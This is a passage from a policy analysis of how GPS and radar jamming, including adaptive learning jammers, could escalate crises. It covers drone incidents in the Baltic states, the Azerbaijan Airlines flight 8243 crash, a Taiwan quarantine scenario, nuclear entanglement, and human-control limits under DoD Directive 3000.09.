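The hardest night for the Baltic governments came during a large Ukrainian attack on north-west Russia that set the port area of Ust-Luga on fire. Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026) puts the first Lithuanian alert at about 11 p.m., when officials were tracking three drones over Belarus. None of those three entered Lithuania, but a fourth entered from Belarus, passed briefly through Poland, returned to Lithuania and flew north.

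NATO jets found the drone near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, and held their fire because of the danger to people below. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that they later tried twice to destroy it and failed, and that searchers found the remains of one missile in the Biržai district. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) adds that dozens of suspected weather balloons were moving from Belarus towards the border, so radar operators had to distinguish a few drones from many harmless objects. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt on what Lithuania's prime minister called "a difficult night".

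A Lithuanian military official thought something might have disrupted the drone during the Ukrainian attack. Three weeks later, Herem still had no confirmed explanation for why a drone that had flown over Lithuania and Latvia that night continued into Estonia.

Governments therefore acted long before they knew the cause, and they could do so safely because their response did not depend on it. The pilots treated the drone as a hazard to people on the ground, regardless of who had sent it or what had diverted it. Retaliation would have required knowing both. Latvia took the same approach on 27 November, when it sent an interceptor drone against another intruder. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that the interceptor returned to its launch site, and the Latvian military did not identify where the intruder had come from.

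### Why NATO and Russia did not fight

None of the 39 incursions led to a battle, but that record gives only limited reassurance. If each had carried the same independent chance of starting one, then at 95 per cent confidence the record would rule out only chances above about 7 per cent per incursion. The reasons no battle followed are more informative than the count.

Time was one factor, since a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 60 kilometres. On 1 September, one of about a dozen drones near the border headed for the Estonian city of Narva, and Estonia had time to activate its ground-based air defences, warn the public and scramble Turkish jets. The drone then turned back without crossing the border, Myronyshena reports. If a battery had fired at it based on its predicted path, the missile would have entered Russian airspace.

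Contact with Kyiv also helped prevent escalation. Ukraine's foreign ministry said it was in constant touch with its partners, and it held Russia responsible because Russia was waging the war and could affect the drones' flight. President Zelensky said Ukraine and its partners were studying the cases to make a repeat less likely. Herem believed the Ukrainian account. It also helped that the drones belonged to a friendly country, but this was not essential. Allied jets shot down suspected Russian drones over Poland in September 2025, and that did not lead to war either.

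The damage was also slight, partly through luck. If each drone that falls has a 2 per cent chance of killing someone, six falls carry an 11 per cent chance of at least one death.

Finally, the governments wanted to keep the incidents small. Pevkur said that in peacetime Estonia could not shoot down every drone or act wherever it liked. Herem said that keeping the country's anti-drone defences ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year, and that calling up reservists for this in peacetime would be unreasonable. But this patience has limits, and in July Romania began shooting down drones.

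Of these protections, low damage is the most exposed to faster electronic warfare. If better spoofing diverted 5 per cent of 2,000 drones instead of 2 per cent, and the same share of those crashed in Estonia, the country would have had about 15 crashes, and the chance of a death in the example would rise to 26 per cent. Contact with Kyiv would still establish whose drone had strayed, but Ukrainian officials could say less about why if the interference was unlike any they had seen.

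Adaptive jamming threatens warning time less, because it does not shorten a drone's flight. Governments would lose that time mainly if they automated the decision to fire, or if jamming blinded the radars that give the warning. Estonia has little radar coverage to spare, since its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Political will does not depend on how fast a jammer adapts, although a crash that killed people would test it.

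### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in Russia, encountered both navigation interference and air defences, and 38 of the 67 people on board died. Grozny was foggy and under Ukrainian drone attack at the time.

Orda.kz's *Azerbaijan's Digital Development and Transport Ministry Comments on Crashed Embraer 190 Investigation* relays the ministry's account of the flight. The aircraft lost its GPS signals in Russian airspace, including over Grozny airport. Bad weather prevented a second approach, and the captain decided to return to Baku. The cockpit recorder then picked up two sounds from outside, 24 seconds apart, and the hydraulic systems began to fail four seconds after the first. The crew reported a bird strike, which shows how easily people who don't expect an attack can mistake it for an accident. They flew on across the Caspian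 Sea and crashed near Aktau, in Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan's interim findings, published a year later, describe metal fragments from outside the aircraft that "may resemble warhead components". Investigators found no traces of explosive on the fragments and could not identify their origin, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025). The investigators had finished examining the aircraft's GPS units but were still reviewing the results. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2025) read the findings as proof that someone had shot the aircraft down. The Kazakh ministry left the causes to its final report, according to APA's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport publishes interim report on AZAL plane crash* (2025). Under international rules, its inquiry does not assign blame.

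Political leaders answered the question before forensic investigators did. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that a Russian air-defence missile had damaged the aircraft. In April 2026, the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation, and described the cause as an unintentional act by Russian air defences. By July, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, considered every issue closed, according to Vesti.az's *Лавров заявил о полном урегулировании вопросов после катастрофы самолета AZAL* (2026).

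The role of the jamming is less certain. Airliners broadcast their position, which they normally get from satellite navigation, and flight 8243's broadcasts stopped when it lost GPS. A missile crew that relied on them would have had less evidence that this was a passenger plane. But military radar can track an aircraft without its broadcasts, and the drone attack gave Russian forces a reason both to jam and to shoot. The jamming may have helped cause the mistake, or the drone attack may have led to both.

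The case supports the fear that a defender under attack will kill the wrong people when jamming makes it harder to tell what is happening. It gives less support to the fear that such a mistake will lead to war, since Azerbaijan and Russia quarrelled over responsibility and compensation for nearly 16 months without either using force against the other.

### Selena Lin's quarantine of Taiwan

Lin (2026), in *Electronic Warfare and Crisis Stability in the US-China Gray-Zone Competition*, imagines interference that lasts for weeks, unlike the brief, separate incidents in the Baltic. Selena Lin, a master's student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the paper for the John Quincy Adams Society, an American network that favours restraint in foreign policy. She borrows the outline from a scenario by the think tank CSIS, in which China imposes a "quarantine" on Taiwan. China's coast guard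 decides which ships may approach and calls this law enforcement, while the navy stays in the background.

In the weeks before the announcement, Chinese vessels briefly disrupt satellite navigation around Taiwan. No episode lasts more than a day. Between 2 and 10 per cent of aircraft over Taiwanese cities detect some disruption, and ships' reported positions jump. The effects are patchy enough to be mistaken for ionospheric scintillation, so Taiwanese officials spend their time checking data instead of preparing a response.

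China then announces the quarantine, and the interference concentrates along the main sea and air approaches. Ships drift off their plotted courses. The Chinese coast guard cites "maritime hazards", which China has partly created, and directs traffic away from Taiwan's ports. Airlines accept new routes for the same reason. Taiwan's coast guard has only 10 oceangoing ships and about 160 smaller vessels to investigate. A large deployment might look like escalation, but holding back would concede control.

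In the last phase, China spoofs military receivers, attacks the timing servers that keep telecommunications networks synchronised, jams satellite links and dazzles commercial observation satellites with lasers. Taiwanese forces speed up their procedures to compensate. Lin argues that each round of adaptation may restore much of their equipment's function but shortens the gap between action and response, leaving them less time to deliberate.

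A numerical example shows how both could be true at once. Suppose a disruption begins every 48 hours. Engineers need 12 hours to restore service, and analysts need 12 hours to establish the cause. Service then works 75 per cent of the time, and leaders have 36 hours to decide on a response before the next disruption. Now suppose new equipment restores service in one hour, and China responds by changing its technique and disrupting service every 12 hours. Service works 92 per cent of the time, but analysts finish each diagnosis just as the next disruption starts, so leaders have no time to decide.

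### How much the scenario depends on its assumptions

The example works only if leaders need a fresh diagnosis every time. They could adopt a standing policy, such as treating interference as harassment unless troops or missiles move. The Baltic governments did something similar when they responded to each drone without waiting to learn its cause. Faster analysis would also help. If software cut the diagnosis to two hours, leaders would have ten hours left in every twelve. Lin asserts that adaptation shortens the interval but does not derive this claim. The interval could lengthen if China ran out of techniques that worked.

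The ambiguity also fades as the scenario proceeds. Scintillation is common in the region around Taiwan, so the early disruptions could plausibly be natural, at least until someone notices that they cluster around ports in daylight. Once Beijing has announced that it controls the approaches, few people would attribute interference there to natural causes. It would still be uncertain whether an invasion will follow. Taipei would be in a worse position than Tallinn, which could ask a friendly government about its drones, because the government best able to explain the interference around Taiwan would be the one applying the pressure.

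China may not go as far as it does in the last phase. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects Beijing to target communication satellites in a crisis but thinks it might hold back because such attacks could escalate and China depends on satellites too. Beijing might also want to keep some of Taiwan's connections open to carry cyberattacks and disinformation.

Lin assumes that both China and the United States want to avoid a major war, so any instability has to arise without an aggressor bent on fighting. She cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that even an advantage in striking first does not make a crisis unstable if leaders believe that restraint can still prevent war. By that standard, interference becomes dangerous when it persuades leaders that war is coming anyway. Lin's scenario does not show this happening. Leaders lose information and hurry, but the scenario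 ends before anyone concludes that war is coming or fires.

It also omits domestic politics and alliances and treats American decisions only in outline. Lin acknowledges this and calls her paper "a warning rather than a prediction". In the Baltic cases, allies and political restraint did much to keep incidents small, so a scenario without them will tend to look more dangerous. Alliances and domestic politics could also add to the danger, for instance if an ally sent warships to escort merchant vessels through the quarantine.

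Lin's account does not require a jammer that learns. She is more concerned with automated systems that combine sensor data and assign targets, which could act on corrupted positions before anyone had checked them. Learning would matter most for its effect on the interval between disruptions. In the example, leaders lost the time they had when that interval fell from 48 hours to 12, and a jammer that found new techniques without waiting for engineers could shorten it further.

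## Jamming, early warning and nuclear escalation

The most damaging misreading would be for a state to mistake the loss of warning radars or satellite links in a conventional war for the start of a nuclear attack, a danger Posen warned about. Whether jamming could cause this depends first on how much nuclear and conventional forces rely on the same equipment.

### What nuclear forces need from the spectrum

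A nuclear-armed state must know whether missiles are coming, and its leaders must be able to command its forces. Americans call the equipment for both tasks nuclear command, control and communications. The Nautilus Institute's *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* defines it as a survivable network that connects the president to every nuclear-capable force.

Two kinds of sensor usually provide warning of a missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and large ground-based radars detect the missile later, when it rises above their horizon. Suppose a missile flies for 30 minutes, and the satellites detect it after 2 minutes and the radars after 18. A government with both has 28 minutes' notice, with a second, independent measurement for the last 12. It would have only 12 minutes and a single source if it lost the satellites, while losing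 the radars would leave it with 28 minutes but no way to check the satellite data.

Orders can travel by satellite, by high-frequency radio, through command aircraft, or from low-frequency transmitters that reach submerged submarines. Radio noise can block the link that carries data from a satellite's heat sensor to Earth, but it cannot blind the sensor itself. Warning radars and the links that carry orders can be jammed directly.

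### Which systems are shared

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses "entanglement" for several overlaps between nuclear and conventional forces, including missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and bases that house both kinds of unit. The overlap in warning and communications is the one relevant to jamming. The United States openly acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars also trigger defences against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites. China has revealed less, but some of its missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades, so the two may share communications.

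A country fighting a conventional war therefore has military reasons to attack equipment that its opponent also needs for nuclear war. China, for example, might disrupt American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defences in the Pacific. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls this an "incidental attack". He thinks such attacks are becoming more likely because conventional weapons are improving, the American system relies more on shared equipment and has fewer spares than in the Cold War, and all three powers plan to attack each other's command systems in a conventional war.

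In 2019, Acton judged that only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in England, was likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional ballistic missiles. Russian and Chinese early-warning radars generally could not detect the conventional weapons that the United States then had. He expected longer-range conventional missiles to draw more of these radars into conventional fighting, and hypersonic gliders to draw in early-warning satellites, which are probably the best means of detecting a glider's launch.

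### The argument in five premises

For jamming to lead from a conventional war to a nuclear one by mistake, five things have to be true:

1. Adaptive electronic attack can reach the warning and command systems that nuclear and conventional forces share.
2. The people who operate it may not foresee that it will.
3. The state under attack notices and suspects a deliberate attack on its nuclear forces.
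4. It feels pressed to act before it loses more.
5. There is too little time to discover the mistake.

Small changes in the probability of each premise have a large effect on the probability that all of them hold. If each premise had a one-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all of them holding would be 0.03 per cent. At one in two, it would be 3 per cent, which would be alarmingly high in any war between nuclear powers. Nobody knows the real figures, and the premises are not independent, since a severe crisis would make several of them more likely at once.

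### Can a jammer reach the shared systems?

The most important links are much harder to jam than a drone's. If a satellite 36,000 kilometres up and a jammer 10 kilometres away transmit with the same power towards a ground station, the jammer's signal arrives about 13 million times stronger. But a large dish is directional, and if it is 100,000 times less sensitive to signals from the side, the jammer's advantage falls to a factor of 130. If the link also hops unpredictably among 1,000 channels, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them, and its signal in the channel in use is only about an eighth as strong as the satellite's.

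Learning could recover that factor of 1,000 only against older or cheaper links with weak hopping schemes. Even then, an outside observer of a warning station would have few clues about whether the jamming was working.

Satellites can also receive signals through narrow beams, which reject signals from jammers outside the area they cover. This protects a nuclear command post deep in friendly territory better than it protects a fleet, which needs a beam over waters where enemy jammers may also be present. The fleet and the command post can use separate beams on the same satellite, so interference with the fleet's link need not affect the command post's.

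Early-warning radars are exposed in a different way, because they often stand near a country's borders and look outwards. A radar at sea level has a line of sight to a jamming aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres once the aircraft is within about 400 kilometres; beyond that, the curve of the Earth hides it. An aircraft could get that close without entering the country's airspace.

Spare links and sensors reduce the damage from jamming. If a government has four ways to send an order and jamming has a 20 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of losing all four is 0.16 per cent, as long as the failures are independent. If all four use the same type of receiver, so that a technique that blocks one blocks them all, the chance is still 20 per cent. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman of the US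 Space Force, who asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if the United States spread nuclear command and control across 400 of them. Using many satellites protects better against missiles than against a jammer beside a ground terminal, which interferes with the receiver however many satellites are overhead.

The first premise is therefore plausible for border radars and lightly protected links, but weak for the best-protected links. Losing part of the system could still frighten a government that doesn't know what will fail next.

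### Would the operators foresee the effect?

Because Americans dominated the debate about entanglement, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked Russian and Chinese teams to study it. Acton, Li and Zhao reported in 2018 that most experts and officials in Russia and China did not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They also found little evidence that the American armed forces had fully accounted for it in their war plans. They point out that this confidence is dangerous, because leaders who think such escalation unlikely take fewer precautions in peacetime and are more likely to assume the worst about ambiguous events in war.

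A human crew that jams a border radar knows which radar it has chosen, but a jammer that learns in flight may select its own targets from the signals it receives. Its crew might not know that one of those signals came from a nuclear warning radar. Engineers could program the jammer to avoid certain signals, but only those they have on file, which would not include an opponent's wartime reserve modes.

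### How a government would read the loss

A radar crew would notice strong jamming within seconds. The government's conclusions would depend on why it thinks anyone would jam that radar. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that if American systems had no conventional uses, the only reason to attack them would be to prepare a nuclear strike, but that many of them do have conventional uses.

Suppose that in a conventional war there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear attack, and that an enemy preparing one would disrupt the warning satellites 95 per cent of the time. If the satellites had no conventional use, an enemy with no nuclear plans would perhaps disrupt them 5 per cent of the time. A disruption would then raise the estimated chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear attack to 50 per cent. If the satellites also supported conventional missile defence,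 an enemy with no nuclear plans might disrupt them 60 per cent of the time, and a disruption would raise the estimate to only 8 per cent.

Entanglement thus makes an attack on warning systems more likely, but it also makes each attack weaker evidence of nuclear intentions. The second effect helps only if leaders remember under pressure that the attack may have a conventional purpose. This is why Acton considers greater awareness the simplest remedy.

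Russian and Chinese officers have good reason to suspect that jamming is part of a plan to disable their nuclear weapons. CANOPY WING, the American programme described earlier, allegedly aimed to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear forces. The United States has also long planned for "damage limitation", which means destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can hit American targets. The methods include disabling the weapons without physical force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

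Jamming could be meant to hide a launch even if its effects are temporary, because an attacker may need only a few minutes of concealment.

### Use it or lose it

Acton, Li and Zhao describe three escalation pressures. The first is crisis instability in Schelling's sense, in which Russia or China might fear that it was about to lose its nuclear forces. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which Washington might mistake an attack on its satellites for preparation for nuclear use, even if it did not fear losing its own weapons.

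The third is the "damage-limitation window". To destroy mobile missiles, the United States has to find and track them, which takes sophisticated sensors and communications. If an enemy began to disrupt that equipment during a conventional war, Washington might worry that it could not limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear. It would then have a reason to act while it still could, for example by striking anti-satellite weapons deep inside the enemy's territory.

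In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Kroenig and Massa (2021) reject the idea that such pressures lead to nuclear war. They argue that "use it or lose it" is a false choice, because a government that fears for its nuclear weapons can instead negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, send submarines to sea, move its mobile missiles or surrender. Firing first at a country that can retaliate would provoke the attack the government hoped to avoid. A limited nuclear strike would not help either, because its power to frighten depends on the threat of further strikes, and a state with vulnerable forces cannot make that threat convincingly.

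This argument is persuasive about a deliberate nuclear strike by a calm leader, but less so about the steps that come before one. Several of the safer options that Kroenig and Massa list, such as putting bombers on alert and dispersing missiles, are steps that Acton, Li and Zhao expect Russia or China to take, and that Washington might mistake for preparations to attack. The two analyses agree on much of the initial response but disagree about whether it would end the danger or lead to further escalation. Kroenig and Massa also accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly raise the risk of a nuclear accident.

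They point out that nuclear powers used and threatened dual-purpose systems during the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan without any leader choosing nuclear escalation. A more direct test came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to see the raid as the start of a Ukrainian first strike. Moscow would have been much more alarmed if American aircraft had done the same damage.

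### What the nuclear powers threaten

Official US and Russian policies treat attacks on warning systems more seriously than Kroenig and Massa's argument implies they should. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review kept an older promise to consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", but broadened the definition. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the new wording covered non-nuclear attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". Acton thought the threat was disproportionate and likely to look like bluster.

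The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) uses vaguer language. The Pentagon published the unclassified version on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The Pentagon's review says nuclear weapons are needed to deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", but the passage does not list which attacks qualify. The review also warns that new capabilities in space and cyberspace will probably create "complex and unpredictable pathways" for escalation.

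According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wanted a new nuclear strategy review as of August 2026 to give damage limitation less emphasis, without necessarily dropping it. That would give Washington less reason to act before the damage-limitation window closed, and Russia and China less reason to expect an attempt to disarm them. But Colby also wanted more options for limited nuclear use in regional wars, which could make an opponent quicker to see jamming near a battlefield as preparation for nuclear use.

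Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence, a revised version of which President Putin approved in November 2024, lists enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure as a possible reason for nuclear use if the loss of that infrastructure would disrupt a nuclear response. The policy does not limit such action to physical attack, so jamming could in principle qualify if it cut off orders to Russia's nuclear forces. A brief loss of one radar would not obviously qualify.

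In its July 2019 defence white paper, China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", which leaves no exception for attacks on warning systems. Almost all Chinese analysts place great trust in the pledge, according to Acton, Li and Zhao, while foreign officials and experts are more sceptical. Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering a policy of launching its missiles once it detected an incoming attack. Under that policy, disrupting China's warning sensors would be much more dangerous, because China would rely on them to launch its missiles in time. Kroenig and Massa replied in 2021 that the evidence for such a shift was weak.

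### False alarms and the time to correct them

Officers have caught false warnings before. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a bear at the fence of a Minnesota base set off an intruder alarm. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed fighters took off.

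On 26 September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused the Soviet false alarm that Altmann and Sauer cite. A new satellite system signalled one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing.

Petrov's second reason depended on working radars, because a radar's silence is evidence that no missiles are coming only if the radar isn't jammed. If someone had been jamming the Soviet radars that night, Petrov would have had only the number of missiles to go on. The record of restraint comes mostly from cases in which a second source was available, so it is less reassuring about a war in which both sides are trying to remove such sources.

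Kroenig and Massa argue that the shortage of time favours stability. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 kilometres in six minutes. A government could hardly identify it, consult its leaders, decide on a nuclear strike and carry it out in that time, so it would not be tempted to try. This argument holds as long as people have to make each decision in turn. Kroenig and Massa wrote that no nuclear power had a plan to automate its response or delegate launch authority for such cases. Trinkunas and Lin list delegation as one way states might react to new threats to their nuclear forces.

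A government can also make a mistaken launch harder to stop by preparing its missiles in advance. Acton, Li and Zhao suggest that if the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might begin preparing its missiles so that it could launch them at very short notice if its radars then failed or detected an attack. If the radars later gave a false alarm, fewer steps would remain at which someone could stop the launch.

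Software might help people use the remaining minutes better. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Trinkunas and Lin agree that AI could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise, and that surveillance from space gives them more time. But they also warn that nuclear crises are too rare to provide much training data, and that an opponent will try to corrupt what data there are. They suggest keeping older, hard-wired warning systems with human operators, separate from other networks. They would also move American deterrence from fixed land-based missiles to submarines and aircraft. A president would then not have to decide while missiles were in flight and could wait until nuclear weapons had verifiably landed, which would make the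 fifth premise much weaker.

### What the CSIS games tested

In a Modern War Institute essay, James Johnson argues that AI-enhanced cyberattacks on nuclear command systems could create "use it or lose it" pressure, even if the attacks were part of a limited conventional strike and hit those systems by mistake. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that researchers had not tested such claims, and describes an experiment that tried to test them.

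In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played the leaders of Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same information, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its forces. CSIS had scripted Purple's moves, so Purple escalated whatever the players did.

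In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24. In the second, Purple fired missiles at the ally's bases amid widespread jamming and cyberattacks. In the third, Purple struck Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons and threatened nuclear use. This last round closely resembles the situation described in the argument about entanglement.

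Knowledge of Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' overall strategy or their estimates of nuclear risk, but it did affect their choices in the third round. Players who did not know what AI Purple possessed chose stronger conventional attacks because they thought a harder blow would end the crisis sooner, while those who knew kept their strikes limited. Both groups stayed below the nuclear threshold even after losing warning radars, which fits Kroenig and Massa's view better than Johnson's.

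The result is limited because a comparison of two groups of 14 or 15 people can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as one between 50 and 92 per cent. This estimate uses the formula applied earlier to a radio's channels. The study also compared only known and unknown AI, as no group faced a rival without AI. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, more levels of AI and more participants from outside the United States.

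In the discussions, some players feared that cutting Purple's communications would deprive its software of new information, so it would keep giving Purple's leaders outdated advice. CSIS concludes that a state should disrupt an opponent's algorithms without completely blinding the opponent, and refers to the "dead hand", a Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been destroyed. This advice is hard to follow in practice because electronic attackers can control how much noise they transmit more easily than how much the opponent can still see.

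### What learning adds to ordinary jamming

Ordinary jammers already pose most of this danger. A crew with a powerful transmitter and a stored technique can blind a border radar today. A frightened government would face the same choice whether an engineer or an algorithm had designed the noise. Learning does not directly affect the fourth premise, which depends on politics and on how well a state's nuclear forces can survive an attack.

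Machine learning could make the second premise more likely, because a jammer that picks its own targets and techniques may disturb a warning system its owner didn't intend to affect. It could also make the third more likely, because a waveform that a machine found in minutes can look like the product of long preparation. If learning doubled the chance of both premises in the one-in-five example, the chance of the whole chain would rise fourfold, from 0.03 to 0.13 per cent.

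Defenders can also learn to counter jamming. Warning radars that recover quickly would shrink a surprise attacker's advantage. If nobody had launched a missile, they could also show a frightened government that none was coming.

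## Limits on adaptive systems: human control, testing and agreements

One way to stop a learning jammer from blinding a nuclear warning radar is to build it so that it cannot transmit on the radar's frequency. Such a limit has to work as fast as the jammer does. If it is also meant to reassure an opponent, the opponent needs some way to check it, and a government that fears falling behind will accept it only if it gives up little military capability. Several technical limits act quickly and sacrifice little capability, but an opponent can seldom verify them. Agreements between states work far too slowly to stop a jammer, though they can help people explain an incident afterwards.

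### Frequencies that are off limits

American forces already keep a joint restricted frequency list of signals that their own jamming crews must treat with care. Planners write it for a particular time and area, and American doctrine divides the entries into three groups:

- **Taboo frequencies** are so important that friendly forces must never deliberately jam them. They include international distress and safety channels.
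- **Protected frequencies** carry friendly traffic for a particular operation, and the protection lasts only as long as the operation needs it.
- **Guarded frequencies** belong to the enemy, but American intelligence is listening to them. A commander may still order jamming after weighing the gain against the lost information.

A jammer can comply with such a list however fast it operates. Its software can check each planned transmission against the list almost instantly, and a filter between the transmitter and the antenna can block a forbidden band even if the software fails. Engineers also have to allow for harmonics, the weaker copies of a signal that a transmitter produces at multiples of its frequency. A jammer working at 787.7 megahertz produces one at 1,575.4 megahertz, almost exactly where the main civilian GPS signal lies, so forbidding the GPS frequency alone would not fully protect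 that signal.

The three groups protect friendly traffic and intelligence, so an opponent's missile-warning radar does not clearly fit any of them. Planners could add a fourth group for hostile signals that a jammer must avoid unless a senior leader approves jamming them, but it could cover only signals already on file.

An opponent that discovered the list could also move its battlefield radios into the forbidden bands. Planners could limit that advantage by forbidding a radar's band only within the radar's line of sight.

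To reassure an opponent, a government would have to disclose at least part of the list. Disclosing a large fixed radar would reveal little, because anyone within range can record its frequency. Two rivals could each name the warning radars they want left alone, but they would be much less willing to name the satellite links that carry nuclear orders, since that information would help an attacker.

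### Approving the bounds instead of each signal

Suppose a jammer has 200,000 possible settings (1,000 channels × 20 pulse patterns × 10 power levels) and changes its setting ten times a second. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve a change could check only one in a hundred. Approving every setting in advance, at the same pace, would take 23 days of continuous work. The officer would also learn little, because the effect of a setting depends on which receivers are nearby.

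The same officer could decide in an hour which bands are forbidden, how much power the jammer may use, where it may operate and when it must stop. The jammer could then change signals as often as needed within those limits. The officer would approve a limited range of effects, which a person can judge, and leave the choice of waveform to the machine.

Capping a jammer's power also limits the area it affects. If a jammer 30 kilometres from a border can disrupt a given type of receiver up to 40 kilometres away, its effects reach 10 kilometres into the neighbouring country. Received power falls with the square of distance, so cutting the jammer's power to (30 ÷ 40)², or 56 per cent, of its original level would end the disruption at the border. However, a satellite navigation receiver is much easier to jam than a military radio, so the cap must be set for the most vulnerable receiver that the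 commander wants to spare. Hills and the height of the receiver also change the result.

Caps on power and area are easier to verify than most limits, because monitoring stations across the border can measure the signal and locate the transmitter. A government might resist a low cap in wartime, when it wants to transmit at full power, but in peacetime it has its own reasons to avoid disrupting a neighbour's airliners.

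### Frozen learning, pauses and human approval

A commander could let a jammer keep what it has learned but stop it from learning anything new during a crisis. It would still react quickly by choosing among stored responses. Its owner would know what it could transmit, and an opponent would be less likely to encounter a waveform that looked like the start of a long-prepared attack.

Freezing a system's learning brings back the weakness of a threat library. An opponent also can't verify the freeze, since a jammer with a thousand stored techniques may look just like one that is learning. But armed forces have a self-interested reason to adopt it. They already keep wartime reserve modes secret, and a jammer that learned freely in a crisis would reveal its best techniques before the fighting started. A freeze that a named commander can lift once war begins would fit that practice.

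Persuading a government to stop jamming altogether would be harder, because its halt, unlike the trading pause of 2010, would not bind the other side. The government would give up less by capping automatic growth. In the earlier model, each side answers with 1.2 times the strength it received. If one side's jammers may not exceed four times the starting strength without human approval, and each step takes one second, the contest reaches that cap in about eight seconds. The other side then answers with 4.8 times the starting strength and has no reason to go higher, because the jamming it receives has stopped growing. Its jamming is a fifth stronger than the capped side's, but the capped side's officers have time to find out what is happening.

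That calculation favors the ceiling because it assumes the opponent only reacts. An opponent trying to win the contest could keep adding jammers while the other side waits for permission.

The most valuable limit is a rule that a person must approve any use of force triggered by jamming. It applies at the step where jamming could lead to battle. As the earlier comparison of flight times showed, the delay for approval matters least when the target is far away. Armed forces could therefore accept the rule for attacks on distant transmitters and still allow automatic defence against a weapon that is about to hit them.

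Human approval is a weak check if the officer sees only the jammer's conclusion, as the Patriot crews' misplaced trust in their software showed in 2003. It is a stronger check if the officer also has evidence from another sensor. Outsiders cannot verify compliance with a rule requiring human approval, because a missile launched by software looks the same as one an officer approved.

### How the Pentagon's directive treats jamming

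The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

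In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An updated directive could treat jamming differently, so the details below apply to the 2023 text.

The Department of Defense's 2023 text exempts autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" from senior review. Non-kinetic force works without physical impact, and materiel means equipment. The earlier version, issued in 2012 and amended in 2017, gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of such force. The 2023 text dropped the example but kept the exemption.

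An autonomous jammer almost certainly escapes senior review, although one cross-reference complicates this reading. The exemption applies to force used in accordance with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, and the 2013 version of that directive does not cover electronic warfare, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*. A strict lawyer might conclude that a jammer therefore cannot qualify for the exemption. But the exemption's old wording named electronic attack in the same sentence as the cross-reference, so the Pentagon evidently saw no conflict. The flow chart in the 2023 directive also requires only that a weapon be limited to non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

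The answer changes once someone connects the jammer to a weapon. The table applies the 2023 text to four invented systems.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jammer that disrupts only equipment | Almost certainly not | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| A missile that homes in on a transmitter an operator has chosen | No | A person selected the target |
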